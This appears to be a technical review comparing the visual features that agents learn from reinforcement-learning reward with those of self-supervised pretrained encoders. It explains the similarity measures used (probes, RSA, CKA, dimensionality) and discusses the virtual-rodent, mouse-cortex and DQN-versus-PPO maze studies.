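# Features Learned from Reward Compared with Self-Supervised Pretrained Encoders

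## What is being compared, and how are learned features measured?

An agent that acts from camera images, such as a robot or a game-playing program, needs an encoder, the part of its network that turns each image into a vector of numbers called features. The rest of the agent works from these features. One of the two main ways to get an encoder is to start from random weights and train it along with the rest of the agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a numerical reward. The other is to train the encoder beforehand on images and video without any reward and attach it to the agent. The usual method for this is self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the images themselves. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the common view that, as environments grow more complex, reward-trained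 encoders need more data and generalise worse, even after minor changes to the scene.

*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) studies a virtual rodent that sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour view from its own position and receives signals about the state of its body. It has four tasks: crawling out of a valley, jumping over gaps, tapping an orb twice with a set delay, and finding orbs in a maze. A ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) reduces each image to 128 numbers. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next, combine these with the body signals and produce the 38 numbers that move the limbs. Reward shaped all of these networks in the original agent, including the ResNet. Lindsay and colleagues then took images that the rodent had collected and trained fresh copies of the same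 ResNet without reward, for instance to reconstruct the image or to tell whether two frames were consecutive. The same picture therefore yields two sets of 128 numbers, one from each kind of training.

### How reward reaches the encoder

At each time step $t$, the agent receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ onward, $G_t=\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a situation is the expected return from it under the current policy. Value-based methods, such as DQN (the deep Q-network), estimate a value $Q(o,a)$ for each action $a$ given an image $o$, and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjust the action probabilities directly. PPO also trains a value estimate to make its updates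 less noisy.

The losses train the encoder by backpropagating their gradients through its features. Let $x$ be the features of image $o$, and suppose the last layer of a DQN computes $Q(o,a)=w_a\cdot x$. The training target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If $\delta$ is the target minus the estimate, the loss $\tfrac12\delta^2$ has gradient $-\delta\,w_a$ with respect to the features. The correction to the features at that step is therefore along a single direction, $w_a$, scaled by a single number, $\delta$, whatever the image contained. In a policy-gradient method the loss is $-A\log\pi(a\mid o)$, where $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the policy's probability for the action taken and the advantage $A$ is the return minus the value estimate. This loss corrects the features along directions that separate the chosen action from the others.

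That provides little information per image compared with, say, an error for every pixel. But the weights $w_a$ change during training, and the targets change with them, so millions of corrections in shifting directions can still add up to a rich set of features. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

### Training without reward

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar features to different images. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, write out the loss of SimCLR, a well-known method of this type:

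$$\mathcal{L}_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the network's outputs for two altered copies of the same image, $k$ runs over all the other copies in the batch, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss penalises outputs for other images that lie close to $v_i$. The loss falls as $v_i$ moves closer to $v_j$ and further from the other outputs in the batch. Because the copies are cropped and recoloured, the encoder becomes insensitive to cropping and colour. Grigg and colleagues found that this insensitivity grows with depth, most of all in the last few layers. Reward-free training can therefore discard information too, and what it discards depends on the alterations the designer chose.

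Masked reconstruction hides a large share of an image's patches and trains the network to predict the missing pixels from the visible ones. Every hidden pixel has equal weight in the error, so a small object that matters for control gets no more weight than an equal area of wall.

Self-distillation, used by the DINO family, involves two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The student receives one crop of an image and learns to match the teacher's output for another crop. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, and it has no training loss of its own. Both copies could satisfy this objective by giving the same output for every image, so the method includes steps to prevent that collapse.

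The V-JEPA family applies a related idea to video. It hides regions of a clip and trains a predictor to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes for those regions. Because the targets are features rather than pixels, the encoder does not need to capture unpredictable detail such as the flicker of leaves.

CLIP trains an image encoder together with a text encoder, on pictures from the web and their captions, so that each picture's features match those of its own caption better than those of other captions. Because people wrote the captions, this is not self-supervision in the strict sense, and one would expect it to favour things that people name. Studies of control still group CLIP with the self-supervised encoders because it too is a finished image encoder, trained without the task's reward, that an engineer can plug into an agent in the same way. They include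 ResNets trained to classify labelled photographs for the same reason. A good result for CLIP or these ResNets is evidence for pretraining, but only weak evidence for self-supervision.

### Four training regimes

Papers often merge training regimes that differ in exactly the respect at issue here, namely which losses set the encoder's weights.

| Regime | Losses that set the encoder's weights | Called "from scratch"? |
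|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Policy and value losses | Yes |
| Reward plus auxiliary losses | Policy and value losses, together with reconstruction, prediction or contrastive losses | Often |
| World-model agent | Mostly reconstruction and prediction of what comes next, with reward among the things predicted | Often |
| Pretrained, then frozen or fine-tuned | Reward-free losses before the task; if fine-tuned, losses from the control task as well | No |

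Basic DQN and PPO belong to the reward-only regime. Data augmentation is a borderline case. Training an agent on randomly shifted or recoloured images adds no loss term, but the designer, not the reward, supplies the information that shifts and colours don't matter.

With auxiliary losses the total becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\mathcal{L}_i$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ set the balance. Among the auxiliary tasks that Echchahed and Castro list are reconstructing the image, predicting the next feature vector from the current one and the action, and working backwards from two successive feature vectors to the action between them. Some auxiliary tasks use reward as well. Predicting the next feature vector has a trivial solution, in which every image gets the same features and prediction is perfect, and a reward-prediction loss is one way to rule it out. An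 encoder from this regime is a mixture, and knowing the $\lambda_i$ does not tell anyone how much of the result came from which loss.

World-model agents go further. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences from that model. The world model's loss has three parts, with weights 1, 1 and 0.1:

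$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

DreamerV3's prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ trains the model to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ pulls the model's forecast of the next features towards the features the encoder produces, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ pulls the encoder's features towards the forecast, which makes them easier to predict. To find out which signals matter, Hafner and colleagues ran 14 tasks with either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients stopped from reaching the features. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients, so it would be a mistake to count DreamerV3 as an example of reward-trained vision. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes the world model's training as self-supervised,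 and offers a variant that doesn't use reconstruction.

A pretrained encoder can be frozen, so that its weights stay fixed while the policy learns, or fine-tuned, so that training on the control task changes them further. An encoder fine-tuned with policy and value losses is partly trained on reward. The regimes can also be combined. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, examines pretrained encoders with DreamerV3, a world-model agent.

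Papers may use "from scratch" for agents that learn their features in different ways. Hafner and colleagues use it to describe how DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft, meaning without human demonstrations or a hand-made curriculum. Another author may use it for a plain PPO agent. When a paper reports that pretrained encoders beat training from scratch, the reader has to check what the baseline was. If it was a DreamerV3 agent, both the pretrained encoder and the baseline learned largely from reward-free losses, and the result concerns data and timing far more than reward.

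### What the measures compute

**Linear probe.** A researcher freezes the encoder, collects the features $x_i$ of many images along with some known quantity $y_i$, such as the distance to the orb, and fits the best linear prediction:

$$\min_{W,b}\sum_i\lVert y_i-(Wx_i+b)\rVert^2$$

The score is usually $R^2$, the share of the variance in $y$ that the fit explains on images held out from the fitting; for categories, logistic regression and accuracy take its place. *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks* (2024) has a typical case. The encoder, trained together with the reinforcement learning algorithm, gives 512 features per image. The experimenters reduced these to their 32 main directions of variation and fitted two linear models, one for the sine of the agent's heading and one for the cosine, from which they recovered the angle. (A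 single linear model of the angle would stumble at the point where 359 degrees turns into 0.)

A high probe score shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the agent uses it. A probe can recover the heading perfectly even if the direction that encodes it has no effect on the agent's actions. To establish use, someone has to alter that direction and see whether the behaviour changes. A high score also doesn't show that training put the information there. When Lindsay and colleagues decoded which of the four tasks the rodent was in, untrained networks with random weights also did well, so a probe result is hard to interpret without an untrained baseline. Low scores can mislead too, because the quantity may be present in a form that a linear model cannot extract, or the probe may target the wrong quantity. For example, the rodent needs vision for its tasks, yet its visual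 features predicted its momentary actions poorly. Lindsay and colleagues suspect that vision helps it choose goals over longer periods. Well-chosen probes can still be informative. Echchahed and Castro report one study in which probe results for the current reward and for an expert's action correlated strongly with control performance.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA).** Two encoders may have different numbers of features, and feature 17 of one has no counterpart in the other, so nobody can compare them number by number. RSA compares them through the images instead. For each encoder, one computes a dissimilarity for every pair of images,

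$$d_{ij}=1-\mathrm{corr}(x_i,x_j)$$

where corr is the Pearson correlation between the two feature vectors. Then one correlates the two lists of dissimilarities, often by rank.

This invented example uses four images from the rodent's maze. Images 1 and 2 show an orb, while 3 and 4 do not. Images 1 and 3 are bright, while 2 and 4 are dim. Encoder P groups the images mainly by whether they show an orb, and encoder Q groups them mainly by brightness.

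| Pair | What the images share | P | Rank in P | Q | Rank in Q | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | orb | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 4 | 9 |
| 3–4 | no orb | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1–3 | bright | 0.8 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2–4 | dim | 0.9 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1–4 | neither | 1.0 | 5 | 0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| 2–3 | neither | 1.1 | 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 20, and Spearman's rank correlation for six pairs is $1-6\times20/(6\times35)\approx0.43$. The score is clearly positive even though the two encoders give the most weight to different aspects of the scene, because both place the pairs that share nothing furthest apart. Six pairs are far too few to support a conclusion, and Lindsay and colleagues used 2,048 images, which give about 2.1 million pairs. But a middling score is ambiguous at any sample size, so interpreting it requires checking which pairs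 drive it.

RSA can also test whether an encoder's representations reflect the structure of a task. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) identify pairs of maze positions that are equivalent in a defined sense, such as having the same best action. They then check whether the average cosine similarity between the encoder's representations is higher for those pairs than for all pairs.

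**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA).** Put the features of $n$ images into a matrix $X$ for one encoder and $Y$ for the other, one row per image, and subtract each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

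where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of images, of the pair's dot product under one encoder times its dot product under the other. CKA is therefore close kin to RSA. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives the geometric reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices of image-to-image similarities, and it runs from 0 to 1.

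Rotating the features or multiplying them all by one constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They proved that an index unchanged by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to any two encoders once each has at least as many independent features as there are images. As a result of this sensitivity to stretching, CKA mostly reflects the directions of largest variance. Suppose an encoder has ten uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a second encoder is identical except that one feature is ten times larger. CKA between them is only about 0.34, although a least-squares probe scores exactly the same on both, since it can divide one weight by ten. CKA can also stay high when a feature is lost. If an encoder has two uncorrelated features with variances 100 and 1, and the small one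 is deleted, CKA with the original stays above 0.999, even if the small feature carried the position of the orb and the second encoder is therefore useless for the task.

Trained networks also show this gap between CKA similarity and probe accuracy. Grigg and colleagues trained networks with the same ResNet architecture on small photographs, some with SimCLR and others with class labels. Measured by CKA, the representations of the two kinds of network diverged sharply in the last layers, but linear probes for the class kept improving with depth in both.

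**Participation ratio.** This is the usual estimate of effective dimensionality, the number of independent directions along which the features vary. From the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of the features' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, one computes

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\mu_i^2}$$

Four equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 4, and a single non-zero one gives 1. Eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1 and 1 give $100/34$, about 2.9. A cruder alternative is to count the directions needed to cover 85% of the variance, which here is three. Neither number measures what the directions encode. Random variation can add dimensions just as useful information can, and Lindsay and colleagues found that the last layer of their untrained networks was high-dimensional. Like CKA, the ratio also depends on how strongly each feature varies, so a faint feature barely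 affects it, even if that feature is decisive.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

A loss built on returns contains no term for anything that affects neither the returns nor the choice of action. Two images that call for the same action and have the same expected return can therefore share one feature vector without increasing the loss, however different they look. A reconstruction loss would penalise that merger at every pixel where the images differ. In Echchahed and Castro's example of a car in a city, the colour of the buildings is irrelevant to driving, so nothing in the reward would preserve it. The common conclusion that reward-trained features are "narrow and brittle" combines three claims that need separate tests. The first is that the features retain less information about the scene, which probes can check directly and the participation ratio only indirectly. The second is that they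 serve new tasks worse, which someone can test by training a new policy on top of them. The third is that performance on the original task falls further when the lighting, textures or objects change. One of these claims can be true without another, and losing information can even make features less fragile. An encoder that has dropped the colour of the walls will transfer badly to a task about wall colour, but repainting the walls should not affect its performance on the original task. Echchahed and Castro count compactness and insensitivity to distractions among the marks of a good representation, and they warn that reconstruction can fill the features with irrelevant background.

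### Confounds

Data is probably the most serious confound. A reward-trained encoder learns from the images its own policy collects, which change as the policy improves. A pretrained encoder has usually learned from a far larger and more varied set. *RRL* (2021), which feeds a pretrained ResNet's features to a reinforcement learner, gives this breadth as the reason the encoder stays effective wherever the policy goes. Such an advantage may have nothing to do with the absence of reward. Lindsay and colleagues dealt with this problem by training their reward-free networks on the rodent's own images. How an algorithm gathers data can matter even when comparing two reward-trained agents. DQN learns from stored experience and PPO from fresh attempts, so Halvagal and colleagues added a third algorithm that learns values, as DQN does, but from fresh attempts.

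Architecture affects the measures. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks trained on the same tasks and found that their CKA scores clustered by architecture. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), which uses CKA to compare a DQN's features with those of other models, warns that CKA can understate the similarity between layers of different types. A low score between a small convolutional network trained on reward and a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) trained with DINO could therefore come from the difference in architecture alone.

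Encoders trained inside an agent tend to be small and pretrained ones large, so comparisons between them often vary model size along with architecture. Size also affects performance by itself. Hafner and colleagues found that larger versions of DreamerV3, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, scored higher and needed less interaction with the environment.

The number of seeds, meaning separate training runs from different random starting weights, also matters. Returns in reinforcement learning vary a good deal from run to run, so judging features by return takes many seeds, as Echchahed and Castro note. But large agents take a lot of compute to train, so studies limit the number of seeds. Lindsay and colleagues trained three copies of each of their other networks but only one reward-trained rodent, so their data can't separate the general effects of reward from the effects of that particular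 run.

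## How different are the features when only the training objective changes?

The virtual rodent allows an unusually controlled comparison because its reward-trained and reward-free encoders share the same architecture and family of images. Lindsay and colleagues believed theirs was the first full comparison of this kind to include a network trained by reinforcement learning. They took that network's weights from an agent that Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues had trained for a study of motor control, *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019).

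### How the rodent learned to see

The rodent agent learned four tasks at once. In the bowl task, it starts in a hilly valley and earns more reward the further it gets from the centre. In the gaps task, the reward depends on running along a corridor at a target speed, which requires jumping over the gaps. In the maze task, it earns reward only by collecting a blue orb. In the two-tap task, it must touch an orb with a forepaw and touch it again 800 ± 100 milliseconds later. It earns reward only at the two touches, and a mistimed second touch leads to a time-out. The input includes no task label, so the agent must infer the task from what it sees.

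The image features and body signals enter a recurrent network that estimates value, which Merel and colleagues call the core. The value loss trains the core and, through it, the encoder. The policy is a separate recurrent network that receives the core's output and, directly, the image features. The policy loss does not pass back through the core.

This encoder was not trained only on the agent's own reward. The bowl task was hard to learn alongside the other three, so Merel and colleagues first trained a specialist on it. They then added a loss, with a weight of 0.001 or 0.005, that pulled the new agent's policy towards the specialist's on that task, a technique known as kickstarting. A weight that small probably had little effect on the features.

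### The other networks

Lindsay and colleagues compared the reward-trained encoder with eight other kinds of network, each in three copies. Four learned from labels in the rodent's records. One predicted the reward that followed an image, one classified which of the four tasks the image came from, one predicted the body's orientation (yaw, roll and pitch), and one did all three. Three learned without labels. An autoencoder compressed the image into 128 numbers and rebuilt it from them, a variational autoencoder rebuilt it from a random sample around the image's code, and a contrastive predictive coding network classified whether two frames were consecutive. The eighth kept its random starting weights.

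The reward predictor is a useful control because it uses ordinary supervised learning to predict reward. It makes each prediction from a single moment and does not estimate a long-run return or choose an action. To make the rewards more similar across tasks, Lindsay and colleagues assigned a small reward to several frames leading up to each reward in the maze and two-tap tasks.

The variational autoencoder reconstructed images much more accurately than the plain autoencoder, so some of the differences below may reflect how well each network learned its task rather than its training objective.

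The test set had 2,048 images, drawn equally from the four tasks. For each image, Lindsay and colleagues recorded the activity at four depths of the encoder, R1 to R4. R1 to R3 are in the convolutional part, and R4 is the 128-number output.

### Networks diverge with depth

Copies of a network trained in the same way were nearly alike under RSA. Networks with different objectives were similar at R1, where many scores were close to 1, but became less similar in later layers, and many scores were near 0 at R4. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the loss has more influence on the later layers. The drop also occurred among the reward-free networks, so a low score at the last layer is not by itself evidence of anything special about reward.

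On average, the reward-trained encoder was the least similar to the rest, most clearly at R1 to R3. Its best matches at R1, R3 and R4 included the task classifiers, which makes sense because the agent has to recognise its task by sight.

To track how each network transforms its input, Lindsay and colleagues also compared its four layers with the raw pixels and with the rodent's 38-number motor commands. In the reward-trained encoder, the similarities between images gradually moved away from those of the pixels and began to resemble those of the motor commands. The untrained networks stayed close to the pixels throughout. The reward-trained encoder was again the least typical on average, but the plain autoencoder was almost as atypical in this analysis, so reward is not the only objective that can produce an outlier.

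Grigg and colleagues compared SimCLR with supervised learning, which gives an idea of how much divergence to expect when neither objective involves reward. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, with three runs for each objective. Each block in a ResNet computes a correction and adds it to a running total. Beyond the first few layers, the two objectives produced corrections that had little in common. The running totals still stayed similar through most of the network and diverged sharply only in the last 3 of the 16 blocks.

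SimCLR's features reflected the photographs' classes even though it was trained without class labels, but the supervised networks did not become insensitive to the image alterations used in SimCLR's training. Two encoders can therefore have low similarity at the output even when one has learned much of what the other was trained to learn.

Other work on vision models also finds that the objective matters most late in the network. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting image encoders against hidden tampering, cites a study in which classifiers discarded low-level image statistics more strongly in their later layers. Reward-free objectives also fail to encourage some features. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review, notes that captions rarely mention exact pose or contact, so training on them does not push an encoder to represent geometry.

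Compared with Grigg and colleagues' results, the rodent encoder's low similarity looks ordinary at R4 but unusual at R1 to R3. If a loss mainly affects the late layers, the difference in the early ones may come from some aspect of the training other than the objective. The comparison is rough, though, because Grigg and colleagues used a much deeper network and ordinary photographs.

### Sparse, high-dimensional features

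From R2 onwards, the reward-trained encoder gave most pairs of images activity patterns with a correlation near zero or below it. The task classifier gave the same pairs fairly similar patterns. One way to get such unrelated patterns is for each unit to respond to only a few images. Lindsay and colleagues measured this with lifetime sparsity:

$$s=\frac{1-\frac{1}{n}\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}}{1-\frac{1}{n}}$$

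Here $n$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the unit's response to image $i$. The inner fraction has the same form as the participation ratio and acts as a count of the images that the unit responds to. A unit scores 0 if it responds equally to all 2,048 images, about 0.9 if it responds equally to a tenth of them and not at all to the rest, and 1 if it responds to only one. The reward-trained encoder was sparser than every other kind of network, particularly at R3 and R4.

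It also had more dimensions, by both the participation ratio and the number of principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to cover 85% of the variance. The table gives the second measure at R4, averaged over three copies of each network except the reward-trained one.

| Network | Numbers it has to output | Components for 85% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | 1 | 1.33 |
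| Orientation predictor | 3 | 3.67 |
| Task classifier | 4 | 4.33 |
| All three jobs | 8 | 7 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | 1 | 5.33 |
| Variational autoencoder | 12,288 | 8 |
| Autoencoder | 12,288 | 10.67 |
| Reward-trained rodent | 38 | 22 |

In the supervised networks, the number of components roughly equals the number of outputs, but this doesn't hold for the unsupervised networks. The contrastive network uses five components for a yes-or-no answer, and the autoencoders use about ten to produce 12,288 pixel values. Lindsay and colleagues extrapolate from the supervised networks that the rodent's encoder performs "a 22-dimensional task", but the same reasoning would give the wrong number of outputs for the unsupervised networks.

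The findings on sparsity and dimensionality are also linked, because very sparse features must have many dimensions. In the extreme case, each unit responds to just one image, different for each unit, and every such image adds a dimension.

Even so, the 22 components in the rodent's encoder count against the claim that reward-trained features are narrow, if "narrow" means varying along few directions. The reward predictor had reward as its only target and had the fewest components of all, so the presence of reward in the training target alone does not explain the rodent encoder's 22. Possible explanations are that the rodent's network had to estimate long-run returns, choose actions, and handle four tasks.

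The untrained networks were also high-dimensional at R4, and Lindsay and colleagues infer that the supervised and unsupervised networks learned to be low-dimensional. Reinforcement learning may therefore have preserved the high dimensionality of the random starting weights rather than created it. It did change what the features encode. The reward-trained encoder was sparser than the untrained networks, and its later layers had become less similar to the pixel input, while theirs had not.

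### What the features contain

Lindsay and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict task, orientation and reward from the R4 features, over 20 splits of the data. Each supervised network did well on the quantity it was trained for. The variational autoencoder and the contrastive network did fairly well on all three. The reward-trained encoder did well on task and relatively well on orientation and reward.

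This result is better than one might expect for reward-trained features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) gives the usual argument that features shaped without reward are not tied to particular tasks and so have more potential to transfer. Lindsay and colleagues conclude that reward-trained features may generalise as well. However, their probes are a weak test of this, because task, orientation and reward all matter to a rodent trying to earn reward. An encoder that had discarded everything irrelevant to its tasks could still pass. A probe for something useless to the rodent, such as the colour of the sky, would be a stronger test.

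Lindsay and colleagues tested whether an encoder trained for control contains information about the next movement by training networks with behavioural cloning to predict the rodent's 38 motor commands. A network given only the image did very badly. Adding body signals raised the $R^2$ to about 0.4, but training drove the activity of the visual encoder to zero. Blanking the images made almost no difference, and a network given only body signals did just as well. This agrees with the poor result of the probe on the reward-trained features.

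Lindsay and colleagues' explanation, that vision serves longer-term goals, depends on the recurrent networks to retain what the rodent has seen. Some of the unexplained variance must be noise, because the policy samples its actions from a distribution. But experiments on the agent fit their account. Merel and colleagues found that units in the core typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds, while the policy's units changed within a second. When they silenced 64 units in the final policy layer during the two-tap task, the rodent's spinning jump broke down. When they silenced units in the core, the jump stayed intact but the rodent sometimes missed the orb. This support is indirect, because the observations concern the core and not the encoder that feeds it.

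### Comparison with the mouse brain

Lindsay and colleagues also asked which network's features most resemble those of a real rodent. They used recordings from five visual areas of mice viewing photographs of natural scenes, and showed the networks the same photographs. They compared the networks with the brain areas by RSA and divided each score by the area's consistency between two halves of the trials.

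The reward predictor, the contrastive network and the reward-trained encoder matched mouse cortex best overall. Layer R2 of the reward-trained encoder had the highest average score in all five areas. Lindsay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can do even better than contrastive learning, which earlier studies had found to match mouse cortex well. The evidence better supports a tie, because the contrastive score is an average over three networks while the reward-trained score comes from one, and some individual contrastive networks beat that score, for example in area VISpm.

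Ideally, early layers would match early brain areas and late layers would match late ones. The reward-trained encoder shows this trend, but layer R2 is still its best match for every area. This may be less of a fault than it seems, because *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (2019) found that the mouse's visual areas look more like a broad, parallel arrangement than a strict sequence.

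Results from primate vision are less favourable to reward training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a 3D computer game. The agents predicted responses in early visual areas about as well as a supervised network did, but predicted responses in higher areas less well. The researchers call the result preliminary.

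The closest recent successor is the *Mouse vs. AI* competition (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025). Mice and artificial agents perform the same task, reaching a grey target within five seconds in a virtual landscape of trees and shrubs. The organisers test how well a linear model can predict the activity of the mice's neurons from an agent's features. This improves on showing photographs to a passive animal, and the data cover tens of thousands of neurons. But the baseline agents all learned by PPO from random weights, and none was a self-supervised network. Schneider and colleagues say it is unclear whether the advantage of self-supervised models in passive viewing carries over to an active task.

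Results from the winning entry suggest that more reward training does little to improve the match. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) report that their network scored 0.147 after 60,000 training steps and 0.152 after 1.14 million, 19 times as many. Two networks trained for about 200,000 steps each differed by almost as much, scoring 0.147 and 0.151. Pham and colleagues recommend stopping at around 200,000 steps, although their longest run had the best score. They list no untrained network, so we don't know how much reward contributes to the match. Its contribution could be small, given how much the untrained rodent networks resembled the trained ones.

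### What else differed besides the objective

The rodent study holds the encoder's architecture constant, but not the layers that follow it. In the supervised networks, a single layer turns the R4 features directly into the answer, so R4 has to hold something close to the answer. In the agent, R4 feeds recurrent networks that can process its features much further and combine information over time. Grigg and colleagues saw a related effect in SimCLR, which places a small network between the encoder and the loss. They suggest that this network acts as a buffer that lets the encoder keep richer features. The component counts fit this explanation. The networks with a single layer after R4 have between 1 and 7 components, and the autoencoders, which have a reversed ResNet after R4, have 8 to 11. The study did not include a reward-free encoder trained in front of the same recurrent networks, which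 would help separate this effect from that of the objective.

Regularisation, rather than reward, could also explain the dimensionality result. Lindsay and colleagues trained all the supervised and unsupervised networks with a penalty on large weights, which tends to shrink directions that don't help reduce the loss. They list no such penalty for the reward-trained encoder, and the untrained networks had none. These two kinds of network were the ones that stood out as high-dimensional at R4, though this could be a coincidence.

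The test images may also favor the reward-trained encoder, because all of them came from the agent's own exploration as it sought reward. The encoder might look less rich on views that its policy never visits. On the natural photographs, which provide a partial check, it was still sparser and higher-dimensional than the others, but its lead in dimensionality shrank.

All the conclusions about reward rest on one trained encoder. Each of the other networks had three copies, which agreed closely, and this suggests that random starting weights matter little in supervised and unsupervised training. They could matter more in reinforcement learning, where they also affect which images the agent collects. Merel and colleagues had trained several agents with different random seeds and policy depths, so a comparison across encoders was possible in principle.

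No replication or larger version of the study appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Related work has varied other factors within reinforcement learning. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) found that agents trained only to survive learned distinct features depending on their architecture. Halvagal and colleagues compared different reinforcement learning algorithms.

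## Do the task and the reinforcement learning algorithm change the features?

The rodent study used a single agent to represent reward training in general. But value-based and policy-gradient methods update the features differently, so the choice of algorithm could matter as much as the presence of reward. Halvagal and colleagues trained a DQN and a PPO agent with the same architecture on the same maze. Both agents learned to solve it, but their encoders grouped the maze's positions differently. Their analysis uses two definitions of equivalent positions.

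### Two kinds of equivalence

Theorists describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $r(s,a)$. A symmetry of the MDP is a pair of relabellings, $g_s$ for the states and $g_a$ for the actions, that changes neither the probabilities nor the rewards:

$$P(s,a,s')=P(g_s(s),\,g_a(a),\,g_s(s')),\qquad r(s,a)=r(g_s(s),\,g_a(a))$$

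Merging the states that the relabelling swaps gives a smaller MDP. The mapping from the original MDP to the smaller one is an MDP homomorphism. An agent can solve the smaller MDP and translate the solution back without losing any reward.

Halvagal and colleagues illustrate this with a two-by-two grid. The bottom-left square is $s_1$, the bottom-right is $s_2$, the top-left is $s_3$, and the top-right, which holds the only reward, is $s_4$. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from $s_1$ to $s_4$ swaps $s_2$ with $s_3$. It also swaps the action up with right, and down with left. Moving up from $s_2$ reaches $s_4$, and so does the mirrored move, right from $s_3$. The other moves match in the same way, so $s_2$ and $s_3$ count as one state, which reduces the four states to three. The number of distinct action values falls from 16 to 8.

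Bisimulation, an older criterion, cannot make this reduction because it requires the same action to have the same consequences in both states. Moving up reaches the goal from $s_2$ but hits the wall from $s_3$.

Policy symmetry is simpler. Two states are equivalent if the policy chooses the same action in both. By this definition $s_2$ and $s_3$ are different, since the best action is up in one and right in the other. But they have the same value, because both are one step from the goal. One might therefore expect an algorithm that learns values to give them similar features, and an algorithm that learns action probabilities to give them different ones.

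### DQN and PPO in a labyrinth

The test used a simulated copy of a labyrinth from a mouse study. The path to the goal has six two-way choices. The agent sees the labyrinth from above and receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Both networks have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units, and they differ only in their output layers. PPO's policy and value estimate share one encoder.

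After training, Halvagal and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of positions. In the DQN, pairs that were equivalent under the MDP's symmetry had high similarity, while pairs that shared a best action had low similarity. PPO showed the opposite pattern. The DQN's grouping by symmetry appeared in its fully connected layers, so an analysis of only the convolutional layers could have missed it.

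This contrast is easier to interpret because the two kinds of equivalence mostly pick out different pairs. Only 2.4% of all pairs are equivalent under the MDP's symmetry, while 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, which explains why the DQN's features showed some similarity for same-action pairs. But only 5% of the same-action pairs are symmetric, far too few to account for PPO's grouping.

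Halvagal and colleagues point out that symmetry and value group positions the same way in this labyrinth, so the experiment can't show which one the DQN learned. An encoder that represented only the distance to the goal would also give equivalent positions similar features.

PPO's value loss also trains its encoder, but Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the policy loss had the dominant effect. They note that PPO's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's.

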